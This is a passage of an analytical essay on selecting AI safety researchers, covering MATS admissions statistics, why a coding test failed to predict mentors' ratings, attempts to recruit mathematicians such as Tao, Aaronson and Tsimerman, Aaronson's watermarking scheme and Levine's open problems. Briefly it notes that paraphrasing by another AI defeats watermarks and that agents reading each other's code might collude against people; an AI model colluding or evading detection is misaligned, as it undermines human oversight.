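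A model that reached 77 per cent could sort through thousands of ideas, which would help a field short of experienced people. But it would be scored on how well it matched those people's preferences. If they neglect an important kind of problem, a model could get full marks by neglecting it too.

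## What MATS selects for and what predicts good research

The MATS training fellowship selects promising people before the results of their research are known, much as TASTE asks AI models to select promising proposals. Each cohort places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, and the programme had about 446 alumni by January 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. In the discussion under his post *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd put the acceptance rate at 33 per cent in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. When so many researchers enter a field through one programme, its admissions criteria can affect which problems the field is able to work on.

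### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 people about the talent that AI safety needed, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. From their answers yams, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, described three types of researcher. ("yams" is a pseudonym.)

Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments. Most can run experiments, but they use their own ideas about the problem to decide which ones are worth running. Paul Christiano was one of the examples. Iterators are strong experimenters who test an idea quickly, learn from the result and go on to the next. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating. Few people fit one type exactly, and the types describe how someone works more than how good their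 judgment is. The examples of iterators, for instance, included Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, both known for their research taste.

The interviewees' preferences depended on where they worked.

| Employer | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
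| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

No kind of employer put connectors first, and one interviewee complained of "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". The companies' safety teams had a long backlog of experiments, though iterators there would also have to turn some open questions into experiments. Most small organisations had grown around one connector's idea and had little use for a second connector. Funders of independent research wanted more proposals within a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. University researchers also mostly wanted iterators, though they valued connectors more than the companies did.

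These answers show whom existing organisations would hire, which may differ from what the field needs. One reader of the report compared the interviews to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. One of the authors replied that the report deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organisations. Another reader expected diminishing returns from adding people to the same line of research. An author answered that many interviewees wanted something like fifty iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. Yams, Jones and colleagues warned that the report's priorities held only for the time being. They interviewed people about technical work on present and foreseeable kinds of AI and saw few openings for theoretical research outside that, so an organisation like the early MIRI would hardly have shown up in the answers.

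The three types also differ in how easily a programme can spot them. Iterators have usually already done well elsewhere, and a coding test helps identify them. According to yams and colleagues, if two people get the same score, the one who finished faster is the stronger iterator. A few interviewees thought coding scores or measures of general intelligence would identify connectors as well, but most thought spotting them took long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks.

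MATS decided to weight its intake toward iterators because they were "comparatively easy to identify, train, and place". Ease of placement reflects what employers want, but favouring people who are easy to identify is a streetlight effect, because a programme will admit more of the talent it can easily recognise even if another kind is equally valuable. MATS expected many iterators to grow into connectors' roles with experience. It also planned to give connectors steady contact with other researchers and to avoid judging them too much on early output.

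### The 2026 update

John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They still wanted iterators most, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. MATS argued in its report on the interviews that training people who can set an agenda might do more for the field than training more people to carry out existing ones.

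Research taste was "perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate". Employers had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they looked for recruits who could already choose a direction and work alone. They relied above all on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate. A recommendation can convey things that a test misses, but it also passes on the recommender's views about which research is worthwhile.

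The forecast is only a collection of opinions, and Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 report had held up. His impression was that the three types were still useful, but companies now wanted iterators with exceptional taste, or people who combined the first two types. If the employers are right, MATS built up its supply of iterators shortly before AI began to do much of their work.

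### How applicants got in

MATS mentors choose their own fellows, and their standards differ. Kidd told the podcast *Into AI Safety* that some used coding tests, while Nanda gave applicants an interpretability task of about ten hours.

Until the summer of 2026, groups of mentors reviewed most applications. That summer MATS introduced a central review for its tenth cohort, which about 2,200 people applied to. A language model first screened out those who clearly fell short, and language models then graded the rest against a set of criteria. Roughly 600 people went on to apply to particular "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda. The streams ranked the applicants they wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers.

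About three quarters of the applicants chose the empirical track, which combined their grades into a single score:

$$\text{composite} = 0.50\,R + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

R stands for research skills, S for soft skills such as communication, and T for technical skills. Machine learning engineering made up half of T, software engineering 30 per cent and mathematics 20 per cent. Mathematics therefore counted for only 7 per cent of the total, less weight than it had in MIRI's 2012 recruiting plans.

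The formula favoured experience close to what the mentors already did. MATS kept the full research grade for directly relevant work but multiplied it by 0.85 for neighbouring fields and 0.6 for distant ones, so a top grade of 4 in a distant field would become 2.4. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to finish projects within a few months, but it also makes it harder to enter with a way of thinking that no mentor shares.

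The streams then applied their own preferences. *Are the composite weights right?*, part of an analysis of MATS's applicants from May 2026, estimated how much weight each grade would need to predict which applicants the streams ranked. Research skills got 57 per cent and mathematics 23 per cent, while machine learning engineering got none. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, from the same analysis, found that interpretability streams put particular weight on mathematics and research skills, while streams working on controlling and overseeing AI put particular weight on software engineering and soft skills. Here, at least, the agenda determined which skills the mentors looked for.

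For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS asked all applicants to take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Empirical-track applicants who passed the first stage then took one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Applicants to the other six tracks, including theory and policy, went straight to the streams.

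### A coding test that predicted admission

The fullest evidence on whether MATS's selection works is a May 2026 analysis, *MATS fellow selection*. It is unsigned and hosted on a website that isn't MATS's own, and MATS doesn't seem to have published a version under its name. The analysis refers to MATS as "we" and draws on detailed admissions records, so it looks like an internal document for people planning the next round. Its summaries sometimes disagree with its tables, and the tables are the better guide.

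One of its 31 parts, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, compares applicants' scores on a coding test from the company CodeSignal with whether they later got in and how their mentors rated them. It covers the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts.

For admission it uses the AUC, or area under the curve. Pick one admitted applicant and one rejected applicant at random. The AUC is the chance that the admitted one has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

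$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{admitted}} > s_{\text{rejected}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{admitted}} = s_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose three admitted people scored 80, 70 and 50, and two rejected people scored 60 and 40. There are six ways to pair an admitted person with a rejected one, and the admitted person has the higher score in every pair except the 50 and the 60. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A useless test would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one would have an AUC of 1.

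For performance, the analysis correlates coding scores with an average of four ratings by each fellow's mentor, comparing people's ranks on the two measures.

| Cohort | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Applicants | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seventh | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 499 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 894 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 924 | +0.02 | 71 |

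Applicants with higher coding scores were clearly more likely to get into MATS. This may be because reviewers looked at the scores, or because good coders also had other qualities reviewers liked. Among those who got in, however, better coders didn't receive better ratings. The analysis calls this a robust finding and recommends that MATS drop the coding test or rely on it less.

### How selection can hide a real link

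MATS never sees how the people it rejects would have done, so it can't conclude that a test which fails to rank the fellows would also have failed to rank the applicants. The recommendation relies on that assumption.

Range restriction is one reason. Suppose that coding scores and research performance correlate at 0.3 among all applicants, with both measured in standard deviations of the applicant pool. Performance is then 0.3 times the coding score plus everything else that affects it, and the rest has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.3^2} \approx 0.954$. Now suppose that fellows' coding scores have only 40 per cent of the applicants' spread. Coding adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the spread in the fellows' performance, while everything else still adds 0.954. The correlation among fellows is

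$$r = \frac{0.12}{\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.954^2}} \approx 0.12$$

Each extra point on the test makes as much difference as before, but the fellows' scores are too close together for the benefit to show. With 70 fellows, chance alone typically shifts a correlation by about 0.12 in either direction, so a link this weak could easily go undetected in a single cohort.

Range restriction probably isn't the whole explanation. The correlation averages about −0.09 across the three cohorts, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.23 to +0.05, which excludes 0.12. The fellows may also have kept more of the applicants' spread in scores than the assumed 40 per cent. If scores follow a bell curve, AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78 suggest that admission depended only partly on coding, and the fellows would keep around 90 per cent of the spread. A correlation of 0.3 would then fall only to about 0.27. The spread could still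 have shrunk much more if many applicants did very badly, especially since the analysis gave anyone caught cheating a zero.

A second effect can remove the link completely, or even reverse it, without narrowing the range of scores. It happens when a programme admits people who are strong on one trait or another. In a hypothetical pool of 400 applicants, each is strong or weak at coding and at research judgment, with 100 people in each combination. Strong coding adds 1 point to a person's later performance and strong judgment adds 2.

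| Coding | Judgment | Performance | Admitted? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Strong | Strong | 3 | Yes |
| Strong | Weak | 1 | Yes |
| Weak | Strong | 2 | Yes |
| Weak | Weak | 0 | No |

Among all 400 applicants, the strong coders average 2 points for performance and the weak coders average 1. The programme then rejects the 100 people who are weak at both coding and judgment. The strong coders still average 2, but the remaining weak coders now average 2 as well, because they all have good judgment. An analyst who looks only at the fellows will conclude that coding doesn't matter, although it improves everyone's performance by one point. If fewer applicants were strong at both, the strong coders among the fellows would look worse than the weak ones.

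Something like this may have happened at MATS. The four ratings cover skill in the research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. In the seventh and eighth cohorts, coding scores were almost unrelated to execution, with correlations of −0.09 and −0.08. But they correlated at −0.29 and −0.33 with commitment, and at −0.18 and −0.33 with safety knowledge. We would expect this if some people got in mainly for their coding and others for their safety knowledge and commitment. It would also happen if good coders in general were less interested in safety, which the fellows' data can't rule out. In the ninth cohort, the negative correlations were weaker or absent.

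Another part of the analysis, *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, compares coding test scores with results from a five-hour research engineering test. A stream run by Anthropic and OpenAI gave this test to applicants in the tenth cohort. Both tests measure programming, but among the 87 people who finished, the correlation was only 0.15, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.36. MATS had switched to a different coding test by then, and all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection. Two tests of similar skills barely agreed in this group, which is another reason to be cautious in interpreting the lack of a link between coding scores and mentors' ratings.

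Repeating the comparison in three cohorts doesn't solve the problem, because each went through similar selection. Solving it would require data on people with low coding scores who were admitted without having to make up for them elsewhere. A student group at Yale came close to collecting such data by accident. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that after two years the group's interview scores had shown no sign of predicting which fellows became engaged. That autumn the group admitted everyone it had interviewed, which would let it check the scores across their full range. MATS can't admit 2,200 people, but it could give a few places by lottery to applicants just below the cutoff.

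The tenth cohort contains a small experiment of this kind. MATS let 14 applicants who had missed the usual cut through to the streams because of their coding scores. The streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 weakest applicants who had made the usual cut. Mentors evidently saw promise in some of the coders, but nobody had rated their research yet because the cohort was only starting in May.

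Another argument for dropping the test is that it added little to what the streams already knew. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that adding the coding score to the composite raised the AUC for being ranked from 0.677 to 0.688 in the tenth cohort. That difference could easily be chance. According to the 2024 interviews, almost every job on a large company's safety team requires very good programming, which may be one reason MATS has kept a coding assessment anyway. A test might predict who can get such a job even if it doesn't predict how mentors rate a three-month project.

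### What did predict mentors' ratings

No single feature of an application predicted ratings well in all three cohorts. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the available features, which together accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings (R²) in the three cohorts. The summary incorrectly puts all three figures below 25 per cent.

Even these figures are too high, because a formula fitted to a few dozen people will partly fit chance differences among them. The seventh cohort had about five features and 57 fellows. With that many fellows, five columns of random numbers would on average produce an R² of about 0.09, so the 0.08 is no evidence of prediction. The later cohorts had about nine features and 67 and 55 fellows, and the standard correction for overfitting lowers their figures to roughly 0.23 and 0.12.

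Human review helped in the later cohorts. Reviewers scored applicants' independence in research, publication record, technical skill and motivation to work on AI safety, and these four scores alone gave an R² of 0.16 in the eighth cohort and 0.18 in the ninth. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports that a language model's counts of how many topics each applicant knew at each of three levels gave only 0.05 and 0.06. It rightly calls the comparison unfair to the new system, which uses much more than those counts.

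*Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that publication record was the most consistent of the reviewers' scores and contributed most to predicting whether someone published after the programme. This is unsurprising, as people who have published before tend to publish again. Scoring applicants on publication record also favours those whose earlier problems led to papers over someone who spent two years finding out that a question made no sense and may have nothing to list.

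In the ninth cohort, fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation received an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 from their mentors, against 7.31 for the others. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the others. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, after accounting for the reviewers' scores, having a safety referee did not help predict mentors' ratings. With 86 fellows and seven kinds of referee, some differences of this size will appear by chance. The gaps may also reflect mentors' preference for people who already talk about the subject as they do.

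All of this leaves most of the variation in ratings unexplained. Some of it must come from the match between fellow and mentor, or from a project that happened to work, which even a better application form could never predict.

### Testing for research taste

Applicants to the tenth cohort also took a test meant to measure research taste directly, in which they read a fictional scenario about nanobots and evaluated a possible research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* looked at 393 applicants who took it. Their test scores predicted whether the streams would rank them with an AUC of 0.63, about the same as the composite's 0.62 for the same people. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.03, so the test measures something that the grades for skills and experience don't capture.

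| Result on the test | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exceeded expectations | 64.4 | 26 of 55 |
| Met expectations | 53.2 | 49 of 173 |
| Near expectations | 45.9 | 19 of 91 |
| Below expectations | 34.6 | 6 of 50 |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 64.2 | 3 of 24 |

Nearly half of the top group were ranked, compared with about an eighth of those below expectations. Adding the first half of the test to the composite raised its AUC by 0.05, more than any other addition, though the interval just included zero.

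Mentors' rankings are a weak check on taste, however. The streams evidently knew who had been flagged for cheating, so they may have seen the scores too, and scores will predict decisions that people base on them. The streams also chose whether to require the test. Applicants who took it had better composites on average than those who didn't, so the result may not hold for applicants in general. By May, nobody could yet compare the scores with anyone's research.

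The flagged applicants scored as high as the top group, which suggests that with AI help an applicant can produce answers that the markers consider excellent. On TASTE, by contrast, AI models barely did better than guessing. The two tasks differ, but an invented scenario with a marking scheme may be closer to a puzzle than real research is, because somebody has already decided what the scenario contains and which considerations deserve marks. An applicant who thought the scenario was built around the wrong question might have no way to say so.

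### What mentors' ratings leave out

None of the four ratings covers how well a fellow chooses problems. Mentors could still take this into account, since they don't keep the four ratings very separate. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the strongest common factor accounted for between 60 and 69 per cent of the variation in four cohorts, compared with the little more than a quarter expected if the ratings were unrelated. It concluded that mentors mostly record one overall impression. A mentor who was impressed by a fellow's experiments would probably rate their safety knowledge higher too.

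The ratings also bunch together. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for all four cohorts, with the middle half of fellows typically between about 6.5 and 8. According to MATS, mentors in a 2023 cohort rated their enthusiasm for their scholars continuing at 7 or more for 94 per cent of scholars. If one mentor's 7 means the same as another's 8, much of the difference between fellows' ratings comes from who rated them, which would weaken any correlation with the coding test or any other measure.

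Each MATS fellow writes a research plan during the programme, and the mark reviewers give it is the closest thing MATS has to a grade for problem choice. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these marks correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts, and hardly at all with later publications. The link was weakest in the cohort with the most ambitious marking scheme. Planning research and carrying it out may be separate skills, with mentors mainly seeing the second, or the marks may be mostly noise. The data can't distinguish these explanations. The analysis recommends relying on mentors' ratings to measure success, which would be a mistake if planning is a separate skill and the field needs more people who have it.

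Some employers in the 2025 interviews said that three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A connector may produce nothing useful in that time, and the 2024 report warned against judging connectors by their early results for this reason. A programme that adjusted its admissions to fit these ratings could therefore select against the people it expected to need later.

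### The mentors' problems

Fellows usually work within a mentor's agenda, so the choice of mentors affects what gets studied more directly than any test for fellows. Kidd described selection to *Into AI Safety* as a chain of trust, in which experts help choose the mentors and the mentors choose the fellows. For the summer 2026 programme, 275 people applied to be mentors. Thirty advisers reviewed them, and MATS relied on their judgment to accept roughly the top tenth and reject the bottom two fifths. It chose among the rest partly on past ratings and partly to keep a range of agendas, including some long shots that had few other supporters.

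This process can protect unfashionable work, but only if the experts or the staff recognise its value. Under Kidd's post, one critic said that MATS had got rid of nearly all the mentors working on the real problems and replaced them with people working on "useless but easy problems". The alignment researcher John Wentworth has made a similar complaint about the field's recruits in general. Kidd replied that the criticism referred to two mentors, that he thought both did important research, and that the decision had drawn on expert advice and fellows' feedback. The critic confirmed that he meant those two, but added that he found MATS impressively well run and that most of his disagreement was with the majority of the field.

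Another commenter said that half of recent fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human existence, although they might be better machine learning researchers than their predecessors. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought this was partly true, but had found most fellows very concerned about the threat. Kidd pointed to rising coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements as signs of improvement, and was confident that MATS was getting better at producing researchers, "predominantly as 'Iterators'". Mentors' ratings in the unsigned analysis were roughly flat. Even a clear rise wouldn't have answered the complaint, because a mentor can rate a fellow's work highly even if the critics consider the problem a waste of time.

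## Recruiting leading mathematicians, 2022–2026

MATS tries to identify good researchers before they have proved themselves. Around 2022, people on forums about effective altruism and AI risk suggested recruiting people with established records instead. They most often named Terence Tao, a Fields medallist with major contributions to several areas of mathematics.

### The plan to hire Terence Tao

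One proposal was to offer Tao, or a champion programmer such as Gennady Korotkevich, about $5 million to work on AI safety for a year. The offer could go to any Fields medallist, or to anyone leading alignment researchers would want on a dream team. This appeals to funders because prize committees have already judged who is talented, and one breakthrough would be worth far more than the fee.

Much of the argument was about whether money would work. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI would certainly pay Tao if he came wanting to work on the problem. But whenever Yudkowsky had raised the idea, advisers told him that you can't pay people of that calibre to work on something that doesn't interest them, and MIRI had already found this to be largely true of university professors. Someone else asked how many mathematicians had ever turned down $10 million for a year's work. The question is fair, since hardly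 anybody makes such offers. Another participant had talked to someone at MIRI who thought that AI safety had few mathematical questions ready to work on. If so, money might persuade a leading mathematician to look at the field, but probably not to move into it.

At about the same time, a pure mathematician asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*, where to find the field's coolest mathematics. The mathematician hadn't yet found anything appealing enough and suspected that there might be nothing. In the discussion, they said they liked clear-cut, abstract problems that require no knowledge of how the real world works. An accurate description of alignment's vaguest problems would probably have put them off.

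### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky argued against the plan in item 40 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as people across most subjects.) He described "geniuses" whose achievements outsiders can easily recognise, from fields where it soon becomes clear which results are good. He argued that they might not do equally great work without that quick feedback, and that they had chosen a field where their genius would show, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. He also thought they probably lacked the "mysterious gears" that alignment requires, because few people have them. He seems to have meant the ability, described in item 39, to notice deadly difficulties without needing someone else to persuade you of them.

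Quick feedback is more common in contests than in research mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, was a graduate student when he began working on the André–Oort conjecture, which links arithmetic and geometry. He and two colleagues finished proving it in 2021, more than a decade later. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) recounts that his adviser, Peter Sarnak, kept giving him problems that Tsimerman thought about for months without getting anywhere.

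Mathematicians can count on a reliable check at the end, because experts nearly always agree on whether a proof works, but someone who proposes a new definition of honesty for an AI never gets one. Yudkowsky's essay fits this reading. In the worlds he imagines surviving, half the people going into string theory had switched to alignment and made real progress. String theorists have worked for decades with almost no experiments to test their ideas against, so he evidently didn't think that theorists in general were unsuitable for alignment work.

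His point about choosing a field is partly about motives, since someone who wants to look brilliant may choose problems for that reason. Tsimerman admits to some of this. In his last years of eligibility for the Fields Medal, he gave up fun side projects for work he thought would impress the committee. But most leading mathematicians chose their subject as teenagers, when alignment barely existed, so they can hardly be faulted for not choosing it. Their choices after hearing about it are better evidence of their motives, and by 2026 a few had left secure posts to work on it.

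The rarity of the "gears" doesn't settle the matter either, because the cost of finding someone with them depends on how much more likely leading mathematicians are to have them. Suppose, using invented figures for everything except the $5 million fee, that one person in 10,000 has them and leading mathematicians are 200 times as likely to. Then 2 per cent of leading mathematicians have them, and hiring 50 would cost $250 million and find one such person on average. If mathematicians are only ten times as likely to have them, the expected cost of finding one rises to $5 billion. Nobody has measured the real ratio, and it's hard to see how anyone could, because Yudkowsky called the ability opaque even to himself.

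He also raised a practical difficulty that is harder to answer. The recruits wouldn't know where the real problems were, and neither they nor the people paying them could tell good work from bad. He was slightly more hopeful about promising large rewards to anyone who had already done good work. Funders then wouldn't have to predict who will succeed, but somebody would still have to recognise success, as ARC found when it judged the ELK entries.

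Yudkowsky conceded that "real high-powered talents" have better odds of a core contribution than a random person, especially if they are still in their twenties, are genuinely interested and have done the reading. Christiano, who was in his early twenties when he worked on the Löbian obstacle, matches this description well. But it fits poorly with the original plan, because few people are famous enough to be offered $5 million before they turn thirty.

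### Scott Aaronson looks for a problem

The closest thing to a trial of the plan began that same June. Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, known for his work on the limits of quantum computers. Readers of his blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. In *OpenAI!* (2022), the post announcing his new job, Aaronson repeated his answer. More than money, he needed a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and that caught his interest and suited his skills. He said he had a terrible record of working on topics because he felt he ought to, and he described his career as letting one puzzle after another distract him.

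Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to Aaronson. Aaronson took a year's leave to work there and stayed for two.

He settled on the question of how to recognise text written by a language model. This has more to do with misuse, such as spam, propaganda and cheating on essays, than with alignment. But it had a well-posed version, which was to change how the model picks its words so that anyone with a secret key can detect its writing, while readers without the key notice no loss of quality.

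A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token i a probability $p_i$, and the program normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Aaronson's scheme, which he described in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), a function with a secret key takes the last few tokens and each candidate and produces a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. Without the key, these numbers look random. The program then picks the token with the largest value of

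$$r_i^{\,1/p_i}$$

Suppose there are two candidate tokens, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the function gives them 0.6 and 0.3. Their values are about 0.51 and 0.01, so the first token wins. If the function had given the second token 0.9, its value would have been about 0.66 and it would have won. The first token wins with probability exactly 0.75 because $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$ behaves like a random waiting time for an event that happens at rate $p_i$. Picking the largest value means picking the event that comes first, and the chance that a given event comes first is its share of the total rate, which is $p_i$.

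To a reader, then, each choice looks like an ordinary one. But the winning tokens tend to have high values of r, and someone with the key can recompute those values from the text alone and add up

$$S = \sum_t \ln\frac{1}{1-r_t}$$

In ordinary text, each term averages 1. When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, the token it picks has the larger of two random numbers, so its term averages 1.5. A passage of 100 such choices scores about 150. A person's writing of the same length would score about 100 and would reach 150 only about six times in a million. When the model is certain of the next token, as in a times table, there is no signal.

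Hendrik Kirchner at OpenAI built a working prototype of the scheme. It succeeded as mathematics and gave others something to build on. In 2023 the cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed watermarks that nobody without the key could feasibly detect.

The watermarking work did much less for the original problem. Aaronson said from the start that people could get round the watermark by having another AI paraphrase the text. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's watermarking tool had been ready for about a year but not released. In a company survey, nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users had said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. OpenAI also worried that the tool would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Google added its own watermark to its Gemini chatbot that year, but a cheat can use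 a model without one. The mathematical version of the problem left out users, competitors and the effect on honest writers, which turned out to matter more than detection.

In a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson described his regular calls with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Aaronson would report his progress on watermarking. Sutskever would encourage him to continue, but say that they really wanted a mathematical definition of what it means for an AI to love humanity, on which Aaronson had little progress to report.

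This case shows a researcher's choice of problem unusually clearly. A senior colleague was asking for work on an ill-defined problem, how to define love for humanity, and there was no shortage of money. The recruit worked mainly on the well-posed problem instead, as he had warned everyone he would. He may still have chosen well, because nobody else at OpenAI produced such a definition either, and someone with no good idea about one question may do better to work on another. But anyone who hires a famous puzzle-solver and leaves him free to choose should probably expect him to prefer well-posed problems.

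### Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI

By 2026 AI systems were competing with the people that the 2022 proposals had suggested hiring. That summer OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each. There had been no progress on the main questions in these problems for at least a decade. Willison (2026) observed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

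Tsimerman received his Fields Medal in July and announced the same day that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. He had won an IMO gold medal in 2003, at 15, and got a perfect score the following year. He then retired from contests because he had nothing left to win. He told Quanta Magazine that you find truth and beauty in mathematics when you zoom out, but "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win".

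As a graduate student at Princeton, he spent eight months reading theory and grew increasingly anxious. He went back to Sarnak and said, "I need a problem to work on because I can't keep reading theory". Sarnak gave him one in his least favourite area, and he solved it.

Tsimerman is only partly the kind of recruit that Wei Dai worried about in 2012, someone who is superb at solving a problem once somebody else has chosen it. He noticed this tendency in himself, and after his doctorate he wanted to show that he could set his own agenda. He has since helped develop new mathematical tools as well as proving conjectures. Sarnak calls him a problem solver and a theory builder.

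Sarnak also taught Tsimerman something that contests don't. When Tsimerman reported that he had got nowhere with an impossible problem, Sarnak would say "Great" and give him another, because the aim was to learn what makes hard problems hard. An adviser needs to know a field very well to choose problems that a student will learn from failing to solve. Few people in alignment could do this for a newcomer, and they would disagree about which problems to use.

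Tsimerman's way of finding problems might not transfer well to alignment. He looks for areas where he can use a tool that the established researchers don't have. That is a good rule for a mathematician, and it has worked for him. In alignment, it would lead each newcomer to the part that most resembles their old field, which is fine for one person but leaves gaps if everybody does it.

Tsimerman thinks mathematicians can help by working out how groups of AI agents behave and by proving that the agents will do only what their designers intended. With so much at stake, he told Quanta Magazine, "we need a very high level of assurance". Cohen (2026) reports in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* that he wants to bring the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to the study of AI. But before anyone can prove that a system does what people intend, someone has to specify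 exactly what that is. Tsimerman seems well aware of this. He begins the abstract for his Heidelberg Laureate Forum talk, *AI Safety and Mathematics*, by asking what it means for an AI system to be safe, and he claims only that mathematics "might play a big role".

Tsimerman's reasons for moving differ from Aaronson's. In Ultracold's *World's Best Mathematicians Discuss AI with Me*, he said that he hadn't yet found the same joy in AI research as in mathematics, but felt compelled to switch because the risks were so great. This is evidence against what advisers told Yudkowsky, that such people work only on what interests them. It isn't a clean test, because mathematics had also become less attractive. Tsimerman expects AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years, and has said that many people who enjoy it mainly for the problem-solving may then no longer want to do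 it. OpenAI can also pay far more than a university.

He also took up research without being given a precise question. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper that sorted what he called "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity, into kinds. This is conceptual research, and there are no known answers to check it against.

Some people doubted that OpenAI would make good use of Jacob Tsimerman. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* quotes Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, who compared his move there to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". According to BetaKit, Tsimerman answered that the best place for him to work on safety is inside a company that builds AI.

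He doesn't seem to have published any safety research since joining. He has publicly explained the risks, for instance on an August podcast announced in mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026), and argued that countries should work together on stringent tests for every new model. He also welcomed an open letter from AI company employees who asked for the means to pause or slow development in the United States. So far his reputation has helped AI safety more than his mathematics has, though a few months is much too short to judge his research.

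Tao stayed in mathematics. He told Ultracold's author that AI had caused a crisis of practices and values in the subject, and that mathematicians should focus more on creating knowledge and less on knocking down theorems like bowling pins.

### Lionel Levine's problem collection

In September 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine published *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for the majority of mathematicians, who will never get an offer from OpenAI. He arranged it by mathematical field so that a logician or a geometer can turn straight to the relevant part. Each part includes at least one theorem and ends with an open problem that a mathematician can start on without knowing anything about AI safety. While he was writing the survey, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of further problems in eight research agendas. He published these online as a collection called MAIS.

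Levine's first example uses Löb's theorem, which had been an obstacle for MIRI, to get a more encouraging result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this example, the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

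Two FairBots seem doomed to wait for each other. But let φ be the statement that both of them cooperate. If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. Ordinary arithmetic is strong enough to check this reasoning, so in the notation of the Löbian obstacle it proves

$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can then prove φ itself, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. If arithmetic proves only true statements about the programs, a FairBot also can't be exploited, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

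A real program can't search through endless proofs, so it has to stop at some length k. Levine's open problem asks how large k must be for two such programs to cooperate. He suggests starting with two simple programs and tabulating the smallest k that works. The problem is very well posed, but its bearing on safety is less certain. Levine notes that AI agents that can read each other's code might also collude against people. Today's agents are also neural networks, and nobody can prove very much about those.

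Another problem is about working out what an agent believes from what it does. Imagine an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. Treatment A works only if a hidden factor is present, and B works only if it is absent. Experimenters set the probability α that the factor is present, tell the agent what it is, and see when the agent switches from B to A. Say that B cures 90 per cent of the patients it can help, and the agent switches when α reaches 0.6. If q is the agent's estimate of how often A cures the patients it can help, the two options must look equally good to it at that point:

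$$0.6\,q = 0.4 \times 0.9$$

So the agent acts as if q were 0.6. The numbers are invented, but Richens and Everitt have proved that repeating this procedure can recover a causal model of the environment from the choices of any sufficiently competent agent. Levine asks how many experiments this takes if each shows only one choice.

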